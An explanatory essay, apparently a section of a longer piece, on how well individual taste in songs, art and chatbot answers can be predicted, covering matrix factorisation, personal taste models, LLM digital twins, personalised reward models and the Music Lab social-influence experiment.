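Averages don't help here, because Cleo's and Dev's ratings average 6 for every song and Ana's own ratings also average 6. But Ana agrees with Cleo, only more strongly, and Dev disagrees with both. We can describe this pattern with one number for each song (2, −2, 0 and −4) and one for each person (1 for Ana, 0.5 for Cleo and −0.5 for Dev). Multiplying a person's number by a song's number and adding 6 gives every rating in the table. Ana's missing rating should then be 6 + 1 × (−4) = 2.

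Cleo's and Dev's ratings determine song G's number, and Ana's ratings of the other songs determine Ana's number. Nobody has to say what the numbers stand for, because the program only finds numbers that fit the ratings. Songs with high numbers may be loud, for example. The numbers would fit equally well if every sign were reversed, so the 1 beside Ana's name has meaning only in relation to the songs' numbers.

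Real systems give each person and item a list of such numbers and allow for differences in average rating:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + \mathbf{p}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}_i$$

Here $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the predicted rating of item $i$ by person $u$, and $\mu$ is the average of all ratings. The terms $b_u$ and $b_i$ adjust for how high or low the person's ratings and the item's ratings tend to be. The last term multiplies each of the person's numbers $\mathbf{p}_u$ by the matching number for the item, $\mathbf{q}_i$, and adds up the results. The program chooses values that keep the squared errors on known ratings small. It also penalizes large numbers, to avoid fitting too closely to the ratings of someone who has rated only a few films.

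A competition run by Netflix made this method famous. In October 2006 the company, which then rented out DVDs by post, released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. These covered about 1.2% of the possible customer-film pairs. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings with 10% less error than its own recommender. Within a few months a programmer writing as Simon Funk was near the top of the leaderboard and had explained his simple version of matrix factorisation on his blog.

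No team won until 2009. The winning system's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.857 stars, compared with 0.953 for Netflix's own system and about 1.05 for predicting each film's average. Its squared error was about a third lower than that of the film averages, partly because it learned which customers rate generously. Its error was still about twice the minimum implied by Amatriain and colleagues' retests, but that minimum may be too low for Netflix's customers, who rated films over several years and often shared an account with their families. Netflix adopted matrix factorisation but never used the full winning system, which blended hundreds of models, because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort.

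Matrix factorisation can't predict who will like a song that nobody has rated, or what a person who hasn't rated anything will like. Before Ana has rated much, the best guess about her taste has to be based on the ratings of people like her.

### Levels of taste

The predictor that Phil Goetz sketched in the LessWrong discussion had levels running from human biology down to the individual. Statisticians have a standard way of combining such levels. Suppose that people in Ana's group rate sung tracks 1 point higher than instrumentals on average, but in Ana's first four pairs the sung tracks average 1 point lower. The estimate for Ana is a compromise between the two:

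$$k \times (-1) + (1-k) \times 1, \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of real preferences within the group, $\sigma$ is the noise in a single pair, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If $\tau$ is 1 point and $\sigma$ is 2, four pairs give $k = 0.5$, so the estimate is 0, meaning no preference either way. If the difference is still −1 after 36 pairs, $k$ is 0.9 and the estimate is −0.8. The estimate depends less on the group's taste as Ana's own data accumulate.

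Other people's ratings can also show which differences in taste are common. If people disagree about paintings mostly because some like abstraction more than others do, a program predicting Ana's ratings should first find out how much she likes it.

### What 20 judgements reveal

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, built a model that learns these common differences and uses them to predict new people's ratings. He tested it on ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people in all rated the attractiveness and similarity of faces, the beauty of artworks and photographs, and how funny jokes were.

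For ratings, the model describes each item by eight numbers, $\mathbf{f}_i$, which it learns from people's judgements, computes from the item itself, or both. It describes each person by four numbers, $z$. One neural network, the encoder, reads a person's available judgements and produces $z$. Other networks turn $z$ into personal weights $\mathbf{w}(z)$ and a personal starting point $b(z)$, so the predicted rating is

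$$\mathbf{w}(z) \cdot \mathbf{f}_i + b(z)$$

During training, the program repeatedly computes $z$ from some of one person's judgements, predicts that person's other judgements and adjusts all its networks to reduce the error. After training on hundreds or thousands of people, it can estimate $z$ for a new person from 10 to 20 judgements.

Higashi wanted to know what form differences in taste take, so he compared four versions of the model, each allowing everything that the one before it allowed:

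| Version | Weights | How people can differ |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The same for everyone | Not at all |
| D1 | The common weights times positive personal multipliers | In how much each dimension matters |
| D2 | Any personal weights | Also in which end of a dimension they prefer |
| D3 | Any personal weights, plus a personal adjustment for each item | Also in their response to one particular item |

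Suppose most people prefer faster songs. Under D1, Ana can care about tempo a lot or hardly at all, but she can't prefer slow songs. Under D2 she can prefer slow songs, and under D3 she can also love one slow song because it was playing during her first kiss.

When 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of faces, the population average correlated at 0.590 with an individual's ratings. With 20 ratings from the individual, D1 raised the correlation to 0.622, increasing the variance explained from about 35% to 39%. The more flexible versions generally added little for faces. In another dataset, where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, Higashi found nobody whose overall weights pointed in the opposite direction from the population's.

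The improvement was much larger for artworks. For 553 people rating paintings and other works, D1 raised the correlation by 0.092 after 20 ratings and by 0.123 after 100, bringing the correlation to 0.554. D2 added another 0.021, so some people's preferences ran in the opposite direction. Raters differed most in how they felt about abstract compared with figurative art, and 28% of them fell on the opposite side from the population as a whole.

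The distribution of raters along the dimension had a single peak, so these people don't form a separate group. The population's preference was only 0.62 standard deviations from neutral, and a bell curve centred there would put about 27% of people on the other side of neutral. But only 9.6% had overall weights that pointed against the population's.

The improvement for art still leaves much unexplained. If Higashi's raters resembled the women in Leder and colleagues' study, a perfect personal model would reach about 0.86. D2 with 100 ratings would then have closed about a quarter of the gap in variance explained between shared taste alone and that maximum. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different artworks and raters.

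The amount of disagreement also depends on who does the rating. A new group of 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks. With 100 ratings per person, D1 improved the correlation by only 0.028. To check whether the smaller sample explained this, Higashi cut the original data down to the same size, but the gain there stayed above 0.09. He then trained a model on the new group's ratings, and it gave a gain of 0.085 when predicting the original raters. The new group's data were therefore good enough to learn from, and its members probably disagreed less. Age, culture, recruitment or the rating scale could explain why, but two groups aren't enough to tell.

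The results suggest that demographic labels are a poor substitute for a few ratings. For art, the four numbers in $z$ explained over 80% of the variation in how much people preferred abstract works, but they didn't predict people's age, sex or declared interest in art. Students who disagreed with the majority about art weren't especially likely to disagree with it about fashion or landscapes.

Higashi reanalysed existing data without registering his hypotheses in advance, and he devised the four versions after looking at the first dataset. He warns that a small advantage for D2 doesn't prove that nobody's preferences are reversed, because D1 can imitate a reversal by including the same dimension twice with opposite signs and giving more weight to one of them. He therefore also estimated each rater's weights directly, and his figures for people on the opposite side come from that check.

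He trained D3 only on faces, where it didn't help predict ratings of faces the model hadn't seen. It is therefore still unknown whether people's responses to individual paintings or songs have a stable part that no shared set of dimensions captures. The music scholar who doubted that taste has any usable structure would expect such responses to matter a lot.

For comparison, Higashi also tested a simple method that uses only other people's ratings. With 20 ratings per person, it improved predictions for faces by about 0.04, slightly more than D1 did. Everyone in that dataset had rated the same 102 faces, which made people easy to compare. For the artworks, the method improved predictions by only 0.01 to 0.03. There were over 11,000 works with only about 24 ratings each, so two people often had few rated works in common. D1's features compensated for this small overlap by letting a rating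 of one abstract painting inform predictions about another.

### Why training on one person's ratings worked badly

Bethi and colleagues were much more pessimistic. They trained a separate model for each of their five raters on about 140 of that person's ratings and used it to predict their ratings of 99 other paintings. The correlations ranged from about 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the kind of painting, the question and the training method. For the five raters' average ratings, their neural network reached 0.56 to 0.67. They concluded that predicting individual preferences wasn't feasible with the data and methods they had, and that personal models would probably need orders of magnitude more data from each person.

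Part of this gap would appear even if the models were equally good, because averaging five people's ratings cancels much of their noise and private taste. Based on Leder and colleagues' figures, a model that captured shared taste in abstract paintings perfectly would correlate at 0.73 with the average of five people's ratings, but only 0.43 with one person's. If Bethi and colleagues' result of 0.65 for the average beauty of abstract paintings fell in the same proportion, it would be about 0.38 for an individual. Their network reached 0.40 when they trained it on the individual's ratings and 0.36 when they trained it on the other four people's. For liking, the same calculation gives 0.33 for an individual, but the results were lower, at 0.27.

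The rest has to do with how much the model must learn from each person. Bethi and colleagues' network has about 1.2 million adjustable weights, all fitted to a single rater's 140 ratings. Higashi's model learns nearly everything from other people and estimates only four numbers for each new person. With 100 ratings per person, it reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.58 for his main group of art raters, and about 0.5 for the students in Japan and China. The studies used different paintings and raters, so the difference isn't entirely due to the method.

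One of Bethi and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. For the beauty of representational paintings, their network predicted a person's ratings better when trained on the other four raters (0.39) than when trained on that person (0.34). The others' ratings don't capture the person's private taste, but their average is less noisy. A model trained on both sources might well have predicted better than a model trained on either alone. Ana's model may need ratings from more listeners rather than thousands more from Ana.

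### Songs

The best-known figure for songs comes from *A predictive model of music preference using pairwise comparisons* (Jensen, Saez Gallego and Larsen, 2012), whose model predicted about 74% of choices among 30 tracks. According to Bethi and colleagues, the model described each track by measurements of its sound over short stretches of time. It then used a Gaussian process, which here tends to give similar scores to tracks that sound similar. If Ana picks one quiet piano piece over several rock songs, the model raises its scores for other quiet piano pieces too.

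The 74% may not apply to new music. Thirty tracks form 435 pairs, so unless researchers set whole tracks aside for testing, both tracks in nearly every test pair will also appear in the training pairs.

*TuneJury* uses far more data but doesn't distinguish between listeners. Its training set contains about 17,500 pairs of clips, nearly all of them AI-generated, with judgements from crowdworkers, professional musicians and visitors to Music Arena. It correctly predicted the human choice for 70.9% of 2,035 new pairs, and its accuracy on two outside collections was 71.4% and 71.9%.

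Such percentages depend heavily on how hard the pairs are to judge. When *TuneJury* gave two clips almost the same score, it was right about 46% of the time, no better than guessing. When the scores were furthest apart, it was right about 97% of the time. It reached 91% on pairs built from the musicians' ratings, after the developers had removed pairs with close ratings, but 67% on the largest set of crowdworkers' choices. We therefore can't tell from the 74% and the 70.9% which program predicts musical taste better.

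Two of the developers also judged 30 pairs from Music Arena without seeing how the original visitors had voted. They agreed with the visitors on 19 and 21 pairs (63% and 70%). The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model with no information about the listener may already predict a stranger's choice about as well as another person can. More accurate predictions would probably require information about the listener.

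*TuneJury* may also be less reliable for the songs in Ana's collection than for generated clips. In one outside test, people rated the musical quality of clips from four music generators and of real recordings. *TuneJury* ranked the four generators in the same order as the raters did, but it placed the real recordings third of the five groups, while the raters placed them first. Its training data contained few real recordings, and when people compared those recordings with generated clips, they preferred the real ones only about 59% of the time. This weakness matters more when developers train music generators to raise the *TuneJury* score.

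### How a hit-song predictor reached 97%

*Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (2023) reported 97% accuracy for a program that separated hits from flops using listeners' heart data. Compared with these results, that figure should look suspicious. The program predicted popularity rather than one person's taste, but the mistake behind the figure can also affect personal models.

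Researchers played 24 recent songs supplied by a streaming service, 13 hits and 11 flops, to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. Commercial software turned the heart data into a measure of "immersion", and the researchers averaged the results across listeners to get one set of values per song. A simple statistical model using two measures identified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops.

Twenty-four rows are too few to train a more complex program, so the researchers generated 10,000 artificial rows with the same statistical patterns. They trained a combination of programs on half of these rows, and it correctly predicted 97.2% of the other half.

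Researchers at Princeton University identified the error as data leakage, which means that information from the test data got into the training data. Both halves of the artificial data came from the same 24 songs, with an average of more than 400 rows per song, so a test row was likely to closely resemble rows in the training half. Almost all the weight in the combined program went to a method called nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar training rows and copies their answer. That works very well when the training data contain near-copies of the test data, but it doesn't show how well the program would do on a song outside the original 24.

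The paper also reported that the program classified 23 of the 24 original songs correctly. This wasn't an independent check either, because the artificial data was generated from those songs. When the Princeton researchers split the songs into training and test sets before generating artificial data, the accuracy was little better than chance. They could reach 100% with the original procedure.

The remedy is to split the data first, in a way that matches the claim. To claim that a model predicts Ana's response to new songs, a researcher has to keep some songs out of the training data entirely, along with every pair that contains them. To claim that it works for new people, the researcher has to keep out all the data from some people, as Higashi did. The choice can change the result a great deal. His model's correlation for the attractiveness of faces was 0.622 when other people had rated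 the same faces, but 0.441 for faces for which the model had no ratings.

Including a person's own ratings in the population average is a much smaller leak, but Higashi found that it made the average look about 0.03 more accurate than it was. For faces, this error is as large as the entire gain from adding personal taste to the model.

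## Language models that stand in for a particular person

The methods described so far learn about Ana from numbers, such as her ratings, other people's ratings and measured features. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can also use what she says about herself in ordinary words. It has learned from a huge amount of text how opinions, habits and circumstances tend to go together, so it can guess her answer to a question that nobody else has answered.

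Researchers use language models to stand in for a person in two ways. A simulated respondent, or "digital twin", reads a person's interview or survey answers and then answers new questions as that person. A personalised reward model instead scores the answers a chatbot might give Ana, using a few of her past choices to estimate what she likes. Most tests of these programs concern opinions, personality or chatbot answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about taste in songs.

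### What a two-hour interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 1,052 adults in the United States each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked scripted questions, beginning with the participant's life story, and improvised follow-up questions. The participants then took the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey about politics, religion, family and other subjects. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The paper first appeared in 2024, but its current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

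To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers or both into the model's prompt and told it to answer as that person. They always removed the answers it had to predict. On 150 GSS questions, the predictions matched the participants' first answers this often:

| Basis of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
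| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation's score of 72.8% is 92% of people's own consistency, 79.5%, but giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75% of it. From that baseline, the best simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance to people's own consistency, and the one based on demographics covers about a twentieth. A simulation could also score above 79.5%, just as predictions of Ana's choices could be right more often than her repeat rate.

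A short interview might have been nearly as useful. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so the model seems to depend more on what people said than on how they said it. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

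A conventional program scored 72.6%, about the same as the best simulation, but it needed roughly 840 other participants' answers to each question it predicted. The language model made its predictions without anyone's answers to the question, so its main advantage over the methods in the previous section is that it can attempt new questions. Other people's answers still help when they exist. A smaller language model trained on other participants' interviews and answers reached 75.2%.

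The interviews did not help predict how people would play the economic games. In one game, a participant decides how much of $5 to give to another participant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

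### How a twin can be accurate and still miss the person

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies and compared participants with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

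| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the length of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers. Hundreds of extra questions made no significant difference to accuracy but raised the correlation.

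A small example shows how the two measures can come apart. Four people rate a song from 1 to 7, and two models predict their ratings:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Model P | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Model Q | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0.67 | 1 |

Model P is always off by 1 point on a scale that spans 6 points, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. But its predictions are useless for telling who likes the song more. Model Q ranks everyone correctly but always predicts 2 points too high. A model that predicted 4 for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.92 without using any information about them. Random guesses would average 0.70, so an accuracy of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds.

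The twins had much the same weakness as model P. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer, on average, to the answers the model gave without information about the person (a distance of 0.175) than to the person's own answers (0.252).

A correlation across people is a demanding test because it removes whatever people have in common. A program that ranks songs by popularity fails it because it makes the same prediction about a given song for everyone.

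Correlations from different studies may not be comparable, because some are calculated within each person and others across people. Park and colleagues report that simulations based on interviews correlated 0.83 with people's scores on five personality traits, calculated within each person across the five traits. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a simulation can raise this correlation by reproducing that pattern, and even simulations based only on demographics reached 0.73. The interview-based simulations had a correlation of 0.56 across people, calculated one trait at a time. The difference was larger in the economic games, where the correlation was 0.48 within people and 0.11 across them. People's inconsistency can't explain a figure as low as 0.11, because their own choices two weeks apart correlated 0.44 across people.

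*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same pattern with six models and the same 500-question profiles. Accuracy over 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. In about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than those from random answers.

Still, Park and colleagues' simulations do distinguish between people on the GSS. For questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was about 0.57 with the interview and 0.64 with both sources, after adjusting for how few answers each question allows. The result most likely differs from Peng and colleagues' because Park and colleagues' simulations had information more relevant to the questions. People talk about religion and politics in a long interview, and their other survey answers cover related subjects. Many of Peng and colleagues'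 new studies were only distantly related to the profiles.

Zhang and Ma's results support this explanation. When they predicted answers to personality questions, the most relevant parts of a person's profile worked nearly as well as the whole profile, while demographics did much worse. Newer models may also have helped Park and colleagues, but Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their best average correlation was only 0.232. If relevance is the main factor, talking with Ana about music for twenty minutes would probably reveal more about her taste in songs than talking about her life for two hours.

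Twins can also reproduce a group's overall answers without predicting what each member would say. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly reassigning the twins' answers to different people would leave the overall distribution unchanged, even though each answer would then tell us nothing about the person it was assigned to. If the answers are shuffled only within each experimental group, the difference between the groups doesn't change either. When they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies, they found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. A company could therefore accurately forecast a song's overall popularity using twins that are no good at recommending songs to individuals.

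### Simulated people are too consistent

Park and colleagues ran the simulations of 200 participants twice. The interview-based simulations gave the same answer both times to 96% of the GSS questions, while the participants repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks. The figures were 92% and 58% on the personality questionnaire, and 89% and 53% in the economic games.

This isn't quite a fair comparison, because the model received an identical prompt both times, while the people answered two weeks apart. Consistency also helps when predicting single answers, as it did for Goldberg's models of psychologists.

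But this consistency makes a simulation a poor imitation of how a person behaves. A simulation of Ana might pick song A over song B a hundred times out of a hundred, when she picks it 69% of the time. A model that gives a probability for each answer can avoid this problem if the probabilities are right. A consistent simulation can also be inaccurate. The simulations that repeated their own answers 96% of the time matched the participants' answers only about 69% of the time.

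Simulated people's opinions on different questions are also too strongly correlated. The average strength of the correlation between two GSS questions was 0.12 among the participants and 0.21 among the best simulations. In the five experiments, the simulations exaggerated the effect of the treatment by a median factor of about five.

Some twins also draw on knowledge that the people they represent lack. In one of Zhang and Ma's tasks, people see a number and then estimate how many countries Africa has, and their estimates usually drift towards that number. Twins on three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, between 93% and nearly 100% of the time. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins did in the five models with reported figures.

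### Scoring answers for one user

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot or choose between its answers. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, with a neural network that computes each score from the text. Unlike a standard reward model, a personalised one can give the same answer a different score for each user.

A typical user makes far too few choices to train a network. Researchers have several ways to learn more from this limited data.

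One approach is to describe the user in words. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a user's past choices and write a short description of what that person wants in the current situation. The model writes a new description for each request, since someone may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in a casual chat. It then writes a list of weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. Users could read the description and object to it, which they couldn't easily do if their preferences were represented as a list of numbers.

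Other programs compress a person's past choices into a learned user vector, a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. Higashi's four numbers for each art rater work in much the same way. The vector takes up little storage and is quick to use, but it may leave out details of what the person likes.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning, which means training a program to learn quickly from a few examples. It scores answers for each user with a weighted sum of two scoring functions that all users share. Suppose the functions measure detail and brevity, although in practice the program finds them itself and they may have no such clear meaning. Answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for brevity, and answer B scores 1 and 2. Every new user starts with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so for Ana, A gets 2 points and B gets 1.5, which gives B a 38%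 chance of being her choice.

Ana chooses B, so the program adjusts her weights to make this choice more probable, say to 0.25 for detail and 0.62 for brevity. A now gets 1.37 points and B gets 1.49, so B's chance rises to 53%. During training, the program adjusts the weights using some of one user's choices and tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the two functions so that the next adjustments will work better. Once it has trained on many users, the program should need only a new user's first few choices to get that person's weights roughly right.

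In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first tested the simplest method, putting a user's past choices in the prompt. They then swapped the labels, so that the answers the user had chosen appeared as rejected and the rejected ones as chosen. The swapped examples describe someone with the opposite taste, yet about 86% of the models' previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples, because including them greatly raised accuracy on the training data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the subjects the user had asked about. The models were small (half a billion to just over a billion parameters), so larger ones may do better.

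Their alternative is test-time training, which changes some of the network's weights each time it reads one of the user's past choices:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{k}^+ - \mathbf{k}^-)^\top$$

Here $\mathbf{k}^+$ and $\mathbf{k}^-$ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction in the network that corresponds to high scores, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. After the change, new answers score higher if they resemble the chosen answer and lower if they resemble the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the change in the weights, and with this method it also changed about 78% of the correct predictions.

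### Real users and simulated users

How much personalisation helps depends heavily on whose choices the model has to predict. The first two rows below come from Cai and colleagues, the next two from Zhang and colleagues' work on P-GenRM, and the last three from Wang and colleagues' work on test-time training. PRISM contains people's conversations with chatbots and their judgements of the chatbots' answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. "Filtered" means that earlier researchers selected users and questions for which personal preferences seemed likely to matter.

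| Choices to predict | Who chose | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real users | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Real annotators | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| PRISM, filtered | Real users | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | Real users | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| UF-P-2 | Simulated users | 49.9% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | Simulated users | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 48.8% | 61.3% |

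Even the small gains for real users may not all come from personalisation. Cai and colleagues' best model builds on a newer general reward model than the shared model apparently does. Their version built on the older reward model reached 64.9% on PRISM and 68.8% on the Reddit summaries, only half a point and one point better than the shared model. Part of P-GenRM's advantage could come from writing out its reasoning before it gives a score, which the shared model it is compared with doesn't do.

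P-GenRM improved to 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Chatbot Arena when Zhang and colleagues averaged 16 of its scores for the user together with scores based on eight similar users. Using the similar users' preferences alone gave 57.7% and 66.9%. Other people's preferences seem to help correct an estimate of what the user wants here, but seem to be a poor replacement for it.

The gains are probably much larger for simulated users because those in UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM disagree so much that a shared model does no better than chance. Real users agree more often, so a shared model already captures much of what there is to predict.

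Simulated users may also lack human noise. PersonalLLM creates each of its users from a different combination of existing reward models. Mood and mistakes don't affect a user who always follows such a formula, so a perfect model could predict every choice. Real people are less consistent, which lowers the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach. Measuring how far 65% falls below that ceiling would require asking the same people to choose again. Simulated users are still useful for checking that a method can learn a preference known to exist, but a method that does well on them may have learned to recover formulas that describe real people badly.

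*Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), falls between the two kinds of test. It uses 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover the points and another to avoid them. The model being tested has to pick the answer that covers the points, which counts as correct even though the user never chose between the two. The highest score in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash itself.

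In the main test, the general models saw nothing about the user, so that score isn't evidence that Gemini can predict individual preferences. They could do better than chance because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. Human raters also found the intended answers somewhat more helpful in general, giving them an average of at least 4.89 out of 5 in each subject area, compared with at most 4.55 for the others.

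When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the prompt, the general models became less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another program first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. With the user's real list, accuracy was nearly perfect. Working out what someone wants is therefore harder than checking whether an answer provides it.

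Averages can also hide users for whom a model works badly. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' model was right only about 38% of the time for the tenth of users it predicted worst, which is below chance. Its true accuracy for these users may be higher. PRISM users had about six conversations each, half of them used for testing, so luck greatly affects any one person's result. If a model were 65% accurate for everybody and each user had ten test choices, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. A researcher would need about 85 test choices from Ana to show reliably that a model with a true accuracy of 65% does better than chance for her.

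## What changes a judgement besides the thing being judged

Some of the apparent noise in Ana's choices may come from an input the model lacks, as with her different picks at the gym and at midnight. Suppose songs A and B play first equally often, and she picks A 90% of the time when it plays first and 10% of the time when it plays second. A model given the playing order can predict her pick correctly 90% of the time, but only half the time without it.

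The best way to find what else affects a judgement is to vary one circumstance at random and keep everything else the same. If judgements shift in a consistent direction, the model should include that circumstance.

### Eight runs of the same history

Knowing what other people like can change a person's judgement. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) with Music Lab, a website that offered 14,341 people 48 songs by unknown bands. A student-radio DJ and the music editor of a website for teenagers had checked the list and recognised none of them. Visitors chose a song to hear, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it.

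About a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs, similar visitors and download counts that started at zero, so the experiment could track eight separate histories of the songs' popularity from the same starting point.

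The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much more conspicuous. Each world had about 700 visitors, and the group without counts had about 1,400, which the researchers could split in half for comparison.

They measured a song's success by its share of all downloads, and inequality by the Gini coefficient:

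$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar{m}S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i - m_j|$$

$m_i$ is song $i$'s share of downloads, $\bar{m}$ is the average share and $S$ is the number of songs. $G$ is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets every download. A song's unpredictability is the difference in its share between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds. If it gets 2%, 3% and 7% in three worlds, the differences are 1, 4 and 5 points, so its unpredictability is about 3.3 points.

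The inequality figures below come from a follow-up paper, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). The unpredictability figures come from a reanalysis, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

| | Inequality (Gini) | Unpredictability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
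| Grid, no counts | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Grid, with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Column, no counts | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| Sorted column, with counts | 0.45 to 0.56 | 1.3 |

The average song had a share of about 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 points between worlds is large. Seeing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable. Both effects were larger when the most popular songs were at the top, although the increase in unpredictability between the two experiments fell just short of statistical significance.

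The differences of 0.4 and 0.5 points without counts are roughly what chance variation in who visited would produce, and that variation averages out with more plays. When Krumme and colleagues simulated the second experiment with 100,000 plays instead of about 2,500, unpredictability almost disappeared without counts but fell only from 1.2 points to 0.83 with them.

The group without counts also provides a measure of each song's own appeal. The most appealing songs rarely did badly in any world and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another.

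### Predicting a hit and predicting a listener

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the people in the market would not be enough to remove this unpredictability. In the second experiment, a forecaster who knew every song's share in the group without counts would have predicted a world's shares with only 16% less error than someone who guessed equal shares for all songs. In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older people, the reduction was 38%.

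This is a result about markets, and it doesn't imply that any individual is hard to predict. Suppose Ana always picks song A, Ben always picks song B, and 98 other people pick whichever song is ahead when they arrive. If Ana comes first and Ben last, A wins 99 to 1. If they swap places, B wins 99 to 1. We can't predict the hit from everybody's taste alone, but if we also know the counts each person saw, we can predict all 100 choices perfectly.

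Krumme and colleagues' simulation used a model of this kind, with some chance added. The probability that a visitor's next play is song $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{V_i(\alpha A_i + D_i)}{\sum_j V_j(\alpha A_j + D_j)}$$

$D_i$ is the number of downloads displayed, $A_i$ is the share of plays that the song's title would attract by itself, and $V_i$ adjusts for the song's position on the screen. $\alpha$ sets how much titles matter compared with download counts, and its best-fitting value was 900 for the grid and 200 for the sorted column. If two songs have average titles and equally good positions, but one shows 40 downloads and the other 10, the first is about twice as likely to be played next in the grid and about three times as likely in the column.

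In this model, the download counts don't affect whether visitors download a song once they've heard it. The model still came close to the inequality and unpredictability observed in the experiments, so the counts could have had most of their effect by changing which songs people tried. In the second experiment's worlds, visitors had almost a 50% chance of playing the most popular song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle of the popularity ranking.

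Krumme and colleagues also suggest, on weaker evidence, that the counts didn't affect how much people liked what they heard. They found no relation between how often people clicked on a song and how often they downloaded it after hearing it, but they measured this among people who saw no counts. In the third experiment, people downloaded 19% of the songs they played if they saw counts and 14% if they didn't. The counts may have led people to better songs or made people easier to please.

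A model of Ana therefore needs data on what was on her screen to predict which songs she will play, but may not need it to predict what she thinks of a song she has already heard. A streaming service that treats every play as a sign of liking confuses what people play with what they think of it.

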